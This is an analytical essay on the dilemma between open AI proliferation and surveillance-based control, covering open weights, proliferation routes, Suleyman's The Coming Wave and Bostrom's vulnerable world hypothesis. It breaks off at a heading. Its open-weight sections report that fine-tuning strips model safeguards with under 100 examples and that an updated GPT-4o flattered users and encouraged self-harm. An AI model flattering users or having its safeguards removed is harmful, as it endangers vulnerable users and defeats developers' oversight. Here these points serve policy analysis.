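# The dilemma between open AI proliferation and surveillance-based control

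## What open release means and why control may require surveillance

The dilemma between open AI proliferation and surveillance-based control is the argument that if powerful artificial intelligence spreads unrestrained, someone will eventually use it to cause a catastrophe, but that governments could restrain it only with surveillance and central control on a scale that would also be disastrous. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), define "the dilemma" as the growing likelihood that new technologies, and even their absence, lead to catastrophic or dystopian outcomes. They call the way out "the narrow path", a balance between openness and closure that avoids both outcomes.

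Suleyman narrates the book in the first person; Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. Suleyman helps build the technology he is warning about. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, later worked at Google, then co-founded Inflection AI, and now heads Microsoft AI. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure*, Microsoft has since narrowed his job to its superintelligence effort and to frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their day.

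The word "absence" in the glossary refers to a worry about stagnation, since Suleyman thinks societies that stop developing technology tend to collapse. People mostly argue over a sharper version of the dilemma, which sets "openness-induced catastrophe" against "techno-authoritarian dystopia". The first horn is the claim that unchecked spread of powerful AI leads to catastrophe. The second horn is the claim that preventing the spread leads to surveillance and centralized power amounting to dystopia. The second is less obvious, because governments control plenty of dangerous things without watching everybody. Whether AI is different depends a good deal on how developers distribute it.

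### Open weights and closed models

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries. Once the weights exist, copying them costs almost nothing, because they are just a file.

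Developers decide who gets that file, and the *Report* sets out seven levels of access. At the lowest, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, outsiders can use it through an app. At the third, other people's software can send it requests, and at the fourth, customers can also train it further through the developer's service. Models at these four levels are closed, because the weights stay on computers the developer controls. From the fifth level up, models have open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are examples. The top two levels add the training code and data, with or without restrictions on use.

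People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the code and data. They may also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Such licences seem to help little. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work despite licence terms that forbade it.

A closed model runs behind its developer's service, so the developer can see every request. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls this allows: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, spotting unusual activity, cutting customers off, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and shutting the model down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds checks on who the customers are. Someone who has downloaded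 a model's weights no longer needs the developer's service, so the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. The developer usually has no way of learning that a misuse took place, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that it cannot trace a misuse that does come to light. The markers that identify text or images as AI-made are also easy to strip from a model that runs locally.

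Users can also change a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to alter its behaviour. This is a large part of why people want open weights, since they can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking without paying for the original training. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harm. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fewer than 100 examples can undo them.

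Safeguards can be removed from closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration in which researchers fine-tuned away the safeguards of Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for the latter. The paper concludes that restricting open weights misses the underlying weakness. This is only partly right, because OpenAI could still screen customers' training examples or withdraw the service, while Meta could not control how people fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 already on their own machines.

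The same asymmetry makes open release irreversible. Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it. Websites that host models can take a file down, which has put off many casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but more determined users can look for copies that other people have kept.

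### Five routes by which capability spreads

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more people, groups or states, by any route. Open release is the most visible of at least five routes.

The weights of a closed model are also a file, and they can be stolen. A thief who copied them would have a frontier model without its developer's legal or commercial reasons for restraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so the absence of known cases may partly reflect a lack of serious attempts, or thefts that nobody noticed.

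Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. In July 2026 a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports the charge but doubts that distillation explains much of the quality of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. He quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think its performance could "be explained away by distillation". Ball's opinion deserves some weight because American laboratories, including his employer, would find it convenient to attribute a rival's success to copying.

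If Ball is right, Kimi K3 is largely a case of independent rediscovery, in which a second team reaches a similar capability through its own research. No restriction on access to existing models can prevent that.

Falling costs widen every other route, because more teams can afford to train a model and more people can afford to run one. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong with nearly the same title as the paper above, gives an early example. DeepSeek reported spending $5.576 million on computing to train its V3 model, about one-eighteenth of the estimated cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, which V3 approached on several tests. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and one outside estimate put the company's total infrastructure at about $1.3 billion, so a newcomer would have needed more than $5.576 million to do the same.

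A ban on open weights closes only one of these five routes, and a national ban closes it only partly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two closed models. The next day, Lawfare notes, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Chinese laboratories are now the world's default source of open weights, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, so a purely American ban would miss most of what people download. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop law-abiding American firms while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". The article likens this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed only outlaws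 will have guns, and argues for a ban on dangerous models anyway. But Microsoft, Suleyman's own employer, was among the companies that urged US policymakers in July 2026 to avoid broad restrictions on open-weight models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*.

Open release is only one of the five routes, but it requires much less of the recipient. Stealing weights takes a skilled intruder, and distillation and rediscovery take a working AI laboratory. Open models still require some resources, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observes that the largest take enough hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. An effective ban on open release would therefore do little to stop a rival state, but it would do more to stop a small group. One route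 can also lead to another, since a laboratory that distils a closed model can publish the result and make it permanently available to everyone.

### Four kinds of control

A government that still wants to restrain the spread has to observe something, and people in the debate tend to use "surveillance" for four quite different things it might observe.

One form of control is to monitor developers. In September 2026, Suleyman called for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, which he said would mean disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). The same month, US senators were negotiating a bill that would place a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such controls apply to a small number of companies and may expose their trade secrets,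 but they do not require anyone to read private citizens' messages.

One way to control AI is to monitor chips and data centres. Training and running AI models takes computing power, which comes mainly from specialized chips, and large stocks of chips are hard to hide. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists verifiable logs of training runs, and caps on the computing power available to any job without such a log, as answers to people fine-tuning safeguards away. These measures are an odd fit for that problem, since the paper also reports that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes are enough to remove safeguards. A cap low enough to catch such a small job would also catch a great deal of ordinary computing. The idea looks much more promising for the original training of a frontier model, which takes an enormous amount of computing power.

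A government can monitor users itself or have companies do it. Anthropic already keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can study and shut down attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This monitoring is large in scale, since the company describes Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But it covers only what people do with one service, and a customer who dislikes it can leave.

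Or it can watch whole populations, including people who have never used an AI service. Suleyman fears this outcome, a drift towards "everything and everyone being watched, all the time".

Which of these a government would need depends on who has the dangerous capability. While only a few companies can train such a model and all of them keep it closed, inspectors can visit the companies and their data centres, and the companies can monitor their users. Once people run the model on their own machines, their requests no longer pass through a company's service, and the developer has nothing useful to show an inspector. Monitoring chips may still work for a while, because the largest models need powerful hardware, but it becomes less effective as costs fall. The argument linking open release to mass surveillance is that eventually only people would be left to monitor. On this reasoning, the two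 sides of the dilemma are connected, because the less control a society keeps over developers and their models, the more control over everyone else it would need to get the same protection.

That reasoning is incomplete, because a society can also guard the things an attacker needs besides AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of companies that make DNA to order screening those orders for dangerous sequences. Such screening affects only those companies' customers, though the *Report* adds that there is little concrete evidence yet on how well such measures work against AI-assisted attacks.

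The second horn of the dilemma therefore depends on who must be watched. If watching developers and data centres is enough, control amounts to regulating an industry, with the usual complaints about cost and secrecy. If watching users is enough, the loss of privacy is real but limited to what people type into certain services. The word "dystopia" clearly applies only if control requires watching whole populations.

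### Surveillance without centralization, and the reverse

The control side of the dilemma also combines surveillance, which lets some people see what others do, with centralization, which lets some people decide for everyone else. Either harm can occur without the other.

The June 2026 order is a case of centralized control in which too little surveillance, if anything, made matters worse. The order covered only foreign nationals. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. They stayed off for 18 days. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the government had found "a kill switch for the technology". The shutdown required no monitoring of users, and a company that knew more about its customers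 could have cut off fewer of them.

A ban on open weights could centralize power just as quietly, without any monitoring of the public, by leaving the strongest models with the few firms able to train and host them. This is why Casper and colleagues count the decentralization of power among the main benefits of open weights. A user who has downloaded a model can keep running it after a shutdown order like the one that affected Anthropic's customers.

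The reverse case, surveillance without central control, is easy to imagine, though a clean example is harder to find. Hundreds of independent companies could host AI models, each logging its customers' requests and screening them for misuse, with no authority able to give orders to all of them. People would have little privacy when they used AI, but nobody could switch it off for a whole country. Limits on what a company may collect and how long it may keep it would help those customers, but would not have helped the people who lost access in June 2026. They needed a check on the power to give the order, which Anthropic asked for. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

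## Suleyman's argument, premise by premise

Suleyman's argument covers synthetic biology, meaning the design and engineering of living things, as well as AI. Suleyman and Bhaskar lay most of it out in the first chapter of *The Coming Wave*. As a set of numbered premises, it looks roughly like this:

1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and so they spread to almost everyone.
2. AI and synthetic biology will spread in the same way, and will give small groups the power to do enormous damage.
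3. Some states will respond to that danger with mass surveillance.
4. Halting technology is no way out, because societies that stop developing it stagnate and collapse.
5. So, sooner or later, a powerful generation of technology leads to catastrophe or dystopia.

There is some truth in all four premises, but the conclusion only follows from them with extra assumptions, and some of those are doubtful.

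### Cheap technology and small groups

Suleyman bases the claim about spread on history. He calls this spread a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every foundational technology has followed, from pickaxes to phones. Attempts to resist it have mostly failed. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, cites its example of the Ottoman Empire, which tried to restrict printing and could not.

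There is a selection problem here, because people only call a technology foundational once it has spread widely. A list of foundational technologies will therefore show wide spread, whatever happened to other technologies. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs make a related complaint in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), that historians of technology would find Suleyman's picture of successive "waves" simplistic.

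Suleyman can reply that his argument needs only evidence that AI in particular keeps getting cheaper, not a law of history. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), an interview from the week the book came out, he said that about 20 organizations could then train very powerful models and that 200 million people might be able to within a decade. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who reviewed the book for the *Washington Post*, objects that Suleyman takes exponential progress for granted. DeepSeek's cheap training of its V3 model a little over a year later suggests that Suleyman was right about the direction, though 200 million is still very far off.

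He also concedes one big exception. Nuclear weapons have not spread widely, he told Marketplace, because they are expensive and complicated to make and require dangerous radioactive materials. (He put the number of nuclear powers at seven, down from 11. The usual count is nine.) If he is right, whether a technology spreads depends on its cost and ingredients, so the spread of the hand axe is little evidence that AI will spread too.

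The first chapter's evidence that small groups could be so destructive is thinner, and comes largely from a seminar Suleyman attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. The presenter, whom he doesn't name, explained that a machine for making DNA cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and that someone with graduate-level training in biology could use one. The presenter concluded that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Others at the seminar objected that a disease that deadly must be difficult to create, and that somebody could lock down the databases or secure the hardware.

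Suleyman attributes their reaction to "pessimism aversion", his name for the tendency to look away from dark possibilities. That might explain why they disagreed, but it doesn't show they were wrong. How hard it is to make a pathogen depends on the laboratory work involved, and researchers can measure how much AI would help someone who has the motive but lacks the skill.

### Four features and a narrowing path

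Suleyman thinks four features make the new technologies unusually hard to contain. He calls them asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.

Asymmetry means that a small attacker can badly hurt a large opponent. Suleyman and Bhaskar illustrate this with WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that disabled computers in British hospitals and did up to $8 billion of damage worldwide. Hackers working for North Korea built it around software leaked from an American security service. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old, then stopped it by registering a web address for $10.69. Suleyman fairly counts this as a lucky break, but it also shows that asymmetry can favour the defender.

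Hyper-evolution is improvement so fast that rules are out of date by the time they take effect. Omni-use means one technology serves a huge range of purposes, so AI methods used to search for new medicines can also be used to search for poisons. Autonomy means systems act with less and less human direction, in ways that even their makers can't explain in detail.

Each feature weakens a different kind of control. Because of asymmetry, a government that misses a few attackers may still face a disaster. Because of hyper-evolution, slow regulators may fall behind the technology. An inspector who finds an omni-use model learns very little about what its owner plans to do with it. Controlling the owner of an autonomous system may not be enough to control the system.

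These are all matters of degree, though, and the four leave out an important variable, which is whether the technology favours offence or defence. Suleyman and Bhaskar include it in chapter 13, in a second list of things that affect how containable a technology is. A society could probably live with a lot of proliferation if AI helps people fix weaknesses faster than it helps others exploit them, but even slow proliferation is alarming if AI favours attackers.

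Suleyman also claims that as the technology becomes cheaper, more powerful and more widespread, the risks accumulate and the chance of avoiding both bad outcomes shrinks. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him as saying that humanity must walk the narrow path between them "forever from here on out", and that one misstep is enough to fall off.

This is where the "sooner or later" in his conclusion comes from, and it depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. If the yearly risk stays there, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63% within a century and approaches certainty after that. If the yearly risk instead shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total chance levels off at about 18%. Suleyman assumes something like the first case, or worse. Yet he also wants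 to buy time for safety work, and it's hard to see the point of that unless the second case is possible.

### Surveillance and stagnation

Suleyman words his premise about surveillance modestly, claiming only that "some countries" will react to the danger with technological authoritarianism. He has plenty of evidence that states like to watch people and increasingly can. In a passage that Scroll.in's *A new book shows how the covid 19 pandemic exacerbated digital surveillance* reprints, he says that China has around half of the world's billion CCTV cameras, and that the police in Fujian Province estimated they held 2.5 billion images of faces. He adds that companies and public bodies in London already collect most of what a surveillance state would want, and that the only step left is to join their databases.

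But the Fujian police said their database was for "controlling and managing people", and they didn't build it to stop anyone misusing AI. Suleyman's examples therefore show that governments will use surveillance when it's available, but not that fear of AI proliferation will drive them to it. This makes the second horn more worrying in one way, because a government could reach the dystopia without ever thinking about proliferation. It also makes the link between the two horns weaker than Suleyman suggests, because whether AI stays closed or spreads might make little difference to a government that wants cameras everywhere for other reasons.

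Suleyman also considers a moratorium on AI development. He thinks one is unlikely, since companies and states have too much to gain from AI. He also thinks it would be dangerous, because technologically stagnant societies have tended to be unstable and eventually lose the ability to solve their problems. In a line that Giansiracusa admires, he writes that "Modern civilization writes checks only continual technological development can cash." Suleyman and Bhaskar connect the danger of stagnation to falling populations, which would leave fewer workers to keep everything going.

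That's a decent argument against halting all technology, but hardly anybody proposes this. A country could stop training more powerful AI models and carry on improving vaccines, batteries and crops, and the historical record of stagnant societies gives almost no evidence of how it would fare. It's also unclear whether stagnation causes collapse or the reverse, because a society already falling apart will probably stop inventing things. Suleyman would need to show that AI specifically is indispensable. He believes it is, and he expects AI to help with climate change, ageing populations and food.

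Reviewing the book for the *Guardian*, the legal scholar Scott Shapiro (2023) turns that belief against Suleyman. If AI will solve the climate problem, he asks, why can't it solve the containment problem too? He finds Suleyman "conveniently optimistic", and notes that Suleyman rejects a moratorium having just started a new AI company. The best answer to Shapiro's question is that containment has opponents who, unlike carbon dioxide, adapt to countermeasures and can use the same AI as the defenders. In chapter 12, Suleyman does consider that the new technologies might supply the tools for their own containment, but he worries that those tools would be instruments of total surveillance.

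### Whether catastrophe or dystopia follows

Even if all four premises are true, humanity could still avoid both catastrophe and dystopia by staying on the narrow path. Suleyman accepts that this is possible but thinks it unlikely. His conclusion is therefore a forecast, and it has to be supported by estimates of how likely each outcome is.

Worley mainly objects that Suleyman leaves out incremental adaptation, in which societies adjust to new technologies gradually, with unremarkable results. Others have since described what this might involve. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, written after Anthropic's Mythos model proved alarmingly good at cyberattacks, recommends better patching and sturdier infrastructure over ever-tighter limits on access. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer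 has shown it to be.

Suleyman's best reply to Worley is that people adapt by learning from mistakes, so they have to survive the early ones. Companies can patch their software after a cyberattack. People could also learn from an engineered pandemic, but possibly only after millions had died. Worley's objection therefore seems to me too optimistic about biology but quite strong for cyberattacks, where most damage can be repaired.

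Suleyman has himself objected to an either-or choice in other people's thinking about AI. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer argue that the debate about governing AI is stuck in a "dangerous false dilemma" between using AI to expand national power and stifling it to avoid its risks.

The two outcomes could also both happen. The book's glossary speaks of "catastrophic and/or dystopian outcomes", and Suleyman expects the new technologies to centralize and decentralize power at the same time. If only some states adopt mass surveillance, their citizens lose their privacy while a group in another country is still free to build a weapon. Or a catastrophe could come first and persuade frightened voters to accept surveillance they would have refused before. In these cases people would give up freedom and might not get the safety that the word "dilemma" suggests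 they would get in return.

The second horn has a bigger gap. Suleyman shows that some states are likely to go too far, but not that any effective control must be dystopian. He warns against "overreach on control" in another line quoted by Business Monthly, and he recommends audits, licences and treaties, so he clearly thinks some control is acceptable. To prove the stronger claim, he would have to show that everything short of mass surveillance fails. Nick Bostrom tries to show this more directly with his older vulnerable world hypothesis.

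### How containment can be impossible and necessary

Chapter 1 of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and Chapter 13 is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman replied "Yes, exactly" when a Marketplace interviewer asked whether he was arguing for containment while also saying it was to some extent impossible.

Part of the contradiction disappears if the two titles are read as different kinds of statement. The first describes the present. In chapter 13, Suleyman and Bhaskar say that containment is "not possible in our current world", and offer ten steps that might change conditions enough to give it a chance. The second title expresses a need. Both can be true, just as a patient can need a transplant when no donor is available, but needing containment does not make it possible.

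Suleyman also changes what he means by containment. *From the Page* (Rowe, 2025) reprints an extract in which containment includes being able, in some circumstances, to stop a technology from proliferating at all. In chapter 13, a contained technology is one whose ways of failing are "known, managed, and mitigated". Cars have spread all over the world, so they were not contained in the first sense, but seat belts, licences and crash tests arguably contain them in the second. The long history of failed attempts to stop technologies from spreading is evidence against the first kind of containment but has much less bearing on the second.

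Several reviewers doubt even that. Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the proposals naive, and single out the idea of an "Apollo program" for AI safety. The moon landing was a hard engineering problem with a clear finish, but they think an international safety programme would be more like lifting people out of poverty, a contrast they borrow from the economist Richard Nelson. They wonder whether Suleyman is showing some pessimism aversion of his own, though he does say openly that the steps might fail and that he is after marginal gains.

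Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), writing in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, object to Suleyman's reliance on the nation-state. They argue that if almost anyone can eventually use what American or Chinese laboratories invent, no single state can expect to contain it, and states will have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate. Suleyman does call for treaties, and he can fairly ask who besides states could enforce one. But he also describes an "unbridgeable gulf" between wanting to rein in these technologies and wanting to own them. If the gulf is unbridgeable, his treaties are unlikely to succeed, and I would count Khooshabeh and Underwood's objection as the most damaging one the reviewers raise.

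### What Suleyman said about open source in 2023

In a September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Suleyman said his warning about "naive open source" concerned future generations of models. He argued that if developers kept open-sourcing every new frontier model, small groups or even individuals would eventually have powers like those of a state. He admitted that stopping this would be "insanely hard", and praised a critic who had compared it to catching the rain in your hands.

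Suleyman wasn't worried about the open models available at the time. He thought that Llama 2, which Meta had just released, had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and that it was good to have such models available. He judged a release by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already find on the web. He also separated misuse by people, which he saw as the nearer problem, from models acting dangerously on their own, which he thought was about a decade away.

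He also acknowledged that his company at the time, Inflection AI, which had raised more than a billion dollars, stood to gain from limits on free competitors. He called this "a bit of a total conflict of interest" and said he hoped other people would make the argument too. The argument serves his present employer, Microsoft, less well, given its lobbying.

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that removing a model's safety training was "pretty hard" and took significant expertise, but the later fine-tuning of Llama 2 showed otherwise. This strengthens his case against releasing dangerous models, because the safeguards he was counting on are weaker than he thought. He also suggested leaving dangerous material out of a model's original training data, and the ease of undoing safety training doesn't count against that method.

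Suleyman gave two inconsistent timelines for the arrival of the models he feared. One was "in 20 years' time". But he also said he meant models two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023, and he expected models 1,000 times larger within three years, which would mean the models he feared are due now.

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of DeepMind, thinks that it is. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, an interview from June 2026, he says that Mythos could destabilize the whole internet if it got loose. He estimates that Chinese laboratories are about eight months behind American ones, and expects them to release an open-weight model of that strength unless somebody persuades them not to. The US government became alarmed about Mythos in April 2026, so an eight-month gap would put the release around December 2026. Mallaby allows that the gap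 might be 12 or even 15 months, which would move the date to the middle of 2027. Suleyman could still be right about Llama 2, but his distinction between harmless present models and dangerous future ones is no longer very reassuring.

Giansiracusa called Suleyman's stance on open source questionable, because many experts believe that wide distribution is the best way to find and fix a system's faults. This works well for ordinary software, whose users generally want the repaired version, but a person who has downloaded a dangerous model to misuse it doesn't want the repair.

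### Other versions of the dilemma

Suleyman's narrow path resembles an idea from political economy. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between two failures. If the state is too weak, people live under violence or stifling custom. If it is too strong for society to restrain, they live under despotism. A country stays in the corridor when the state and the public both keep getting stronger and each holds the other in check.

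This is more hopeful than Suleyman's version in two respects. Countries have stayed in the corridor for long periods, and some have entered it from outside, whereas Suleyman allows no recovery from a misstep. Acemoglu and Robinson also think a powerful state is compatible with freedom, as long as citizens are organized enough to resist it. Applied to AI, this would mean that the danger of surveillance depends more on who can check the people doing the monitoring than on how much monitoring there is. The comparison is limited because their evidence comes from centuries in which no small group could kill millions of people.

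Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a popular version of the dilemma in a 2025 TED talk. He expects chaos if society gives everyone unrestricted access to AI, and dystopia if it locks AI down in a few companies and governments. Like Suleyman, he wants a narrow path between the two, on which power comes with matching responsibility. His agreement isn't independent support, since he endorsed Suleyman and Bhaskar's book. Unlike Suleyman's, his dystopia is mainly about concentrated wealth and power. He also puts more weight on choice. Suleyman treats the technology's arrival as close to inevitable, while Harris warns that believing this helps to make it true.

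Unlike Suleyman, who weighs two dangers, Mallaby says American policymakers have three conflicting goals, which are to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive. He thinks Washington has neglected the threat of proliferation because it is so preoccupied with China. He would have a federal agency test frontier models before release, as regulators already do with drugs. He would also give up some American limits on chip sales in return for a joint agreement with China against proliferation, including restrictions on the strongest open-weight models.

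Mallaby's plan would monitor developers and chips but leave the public alone. He expects AI to concentrate power in the United States and China, so he may be accepting some of what Harris fears to avoid what Suleyman fears. He and Suleyman disagree largely about how much it will cost to train dangerous models. If Suleyman is right that 200 million people will one day be able to train them, Mallaby's plan would work only for a while.

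## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comes closer than Suleyman to showing that nothing milder than mass surveillance would work, though only for one kind of technology. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was writing about inventions in general and mentions AI only occasionally. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Vulnerable world hypothesis* tentatively traces the worry behind the paper to a speech about atomic bombs that Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945.

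### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

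Bostrom's main example is a variation on the nuclear bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

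Szilard would want to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government closed every physics department, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Physicists abroad would make the same discovery. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but never all of them. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities, and that the survivors would live with police raids, paid informants and on-the-spot executions for possessing forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, civil wars continue until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

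The actual world is closer to this than it may seem. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that one type of American thermonuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne of explosive power, in 2023 dollars. He also quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, who thought that a crude bomb was frighteningly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium. If Taylor was right, the world's protection against nuclear terrorism depends heavily on the scarcity of fissile material such as plutonium.

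### The exact hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for the present world order, which has three relevant features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly objects to what they are doing.
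2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The first feature is easy to overlook because people are so used to it. Murders happen in every well-run state even though the law forbids them. Societies can tolerate this as long as a typical murderer kills one or two people.

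Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for over a decade. In a population of 8 billion, 15% is 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by 15% or less. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction, at a level of harm that even people who distrust surveillance might accept surveillance to prevent.

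The hypothesis has no deadline. "At some point" could mean 2030 or the year 5000, so no run of good luck would refute it.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The glass-and-battery bomb illustrates "easy nukes" (Type-1), the first of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability. In this type, a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization with it. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

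The other types of vulnerability don't require anyone who wants to destroy the world. In a "safe first strike" vulnerability (Type-2a), powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that would likely survive an attack and could retaliate, so striking first made little sense. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would then have had reason to fear an imminent attack, and would have been safer striking first.

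In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), many actors each gain from doing something slightly harmful. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Drivers and factory owners could together devastate civilization in such a world, though none could do so alone.

Finally, people might accidentally destroy civilization with something they had good reason to think was safe. Bostrom calls this "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), after a far-fetched scenario in which a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Hidden mistakes are a realistic danger, though. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. The Manhattan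 Project's scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom considers it lucky that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation instead of that one.

### Four ways to stabilize the world

Civilization could still survive if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and is pessimistic about two of them.

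One option is to restrict technological development. To do this completely, governments would have to stop nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and Bostrom thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers selective restraint. Under his principle of "differential technological development", people delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bomb material easier to produce, and slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for that.

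Another is to change people's motives so that fewer want to cause destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization with some future technology, and Bostrom treats each tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. This reduces the risk by about 10% if the residual now contains a thousand people, and by about 5% if it contains a million.

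This leaves much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. Policing is the remedy for easy nukes, because it can stop individuals whom the threat of punishment would not deter. It does little about a safe first strike, where the danger comes from the states that control the police. Preventing such a strike requires an authority above those states that can enforce an agreement, with inspections as intrusive as necessary. Some cases require both remedies. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that harbours pirates.

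### The high-tech panopticon

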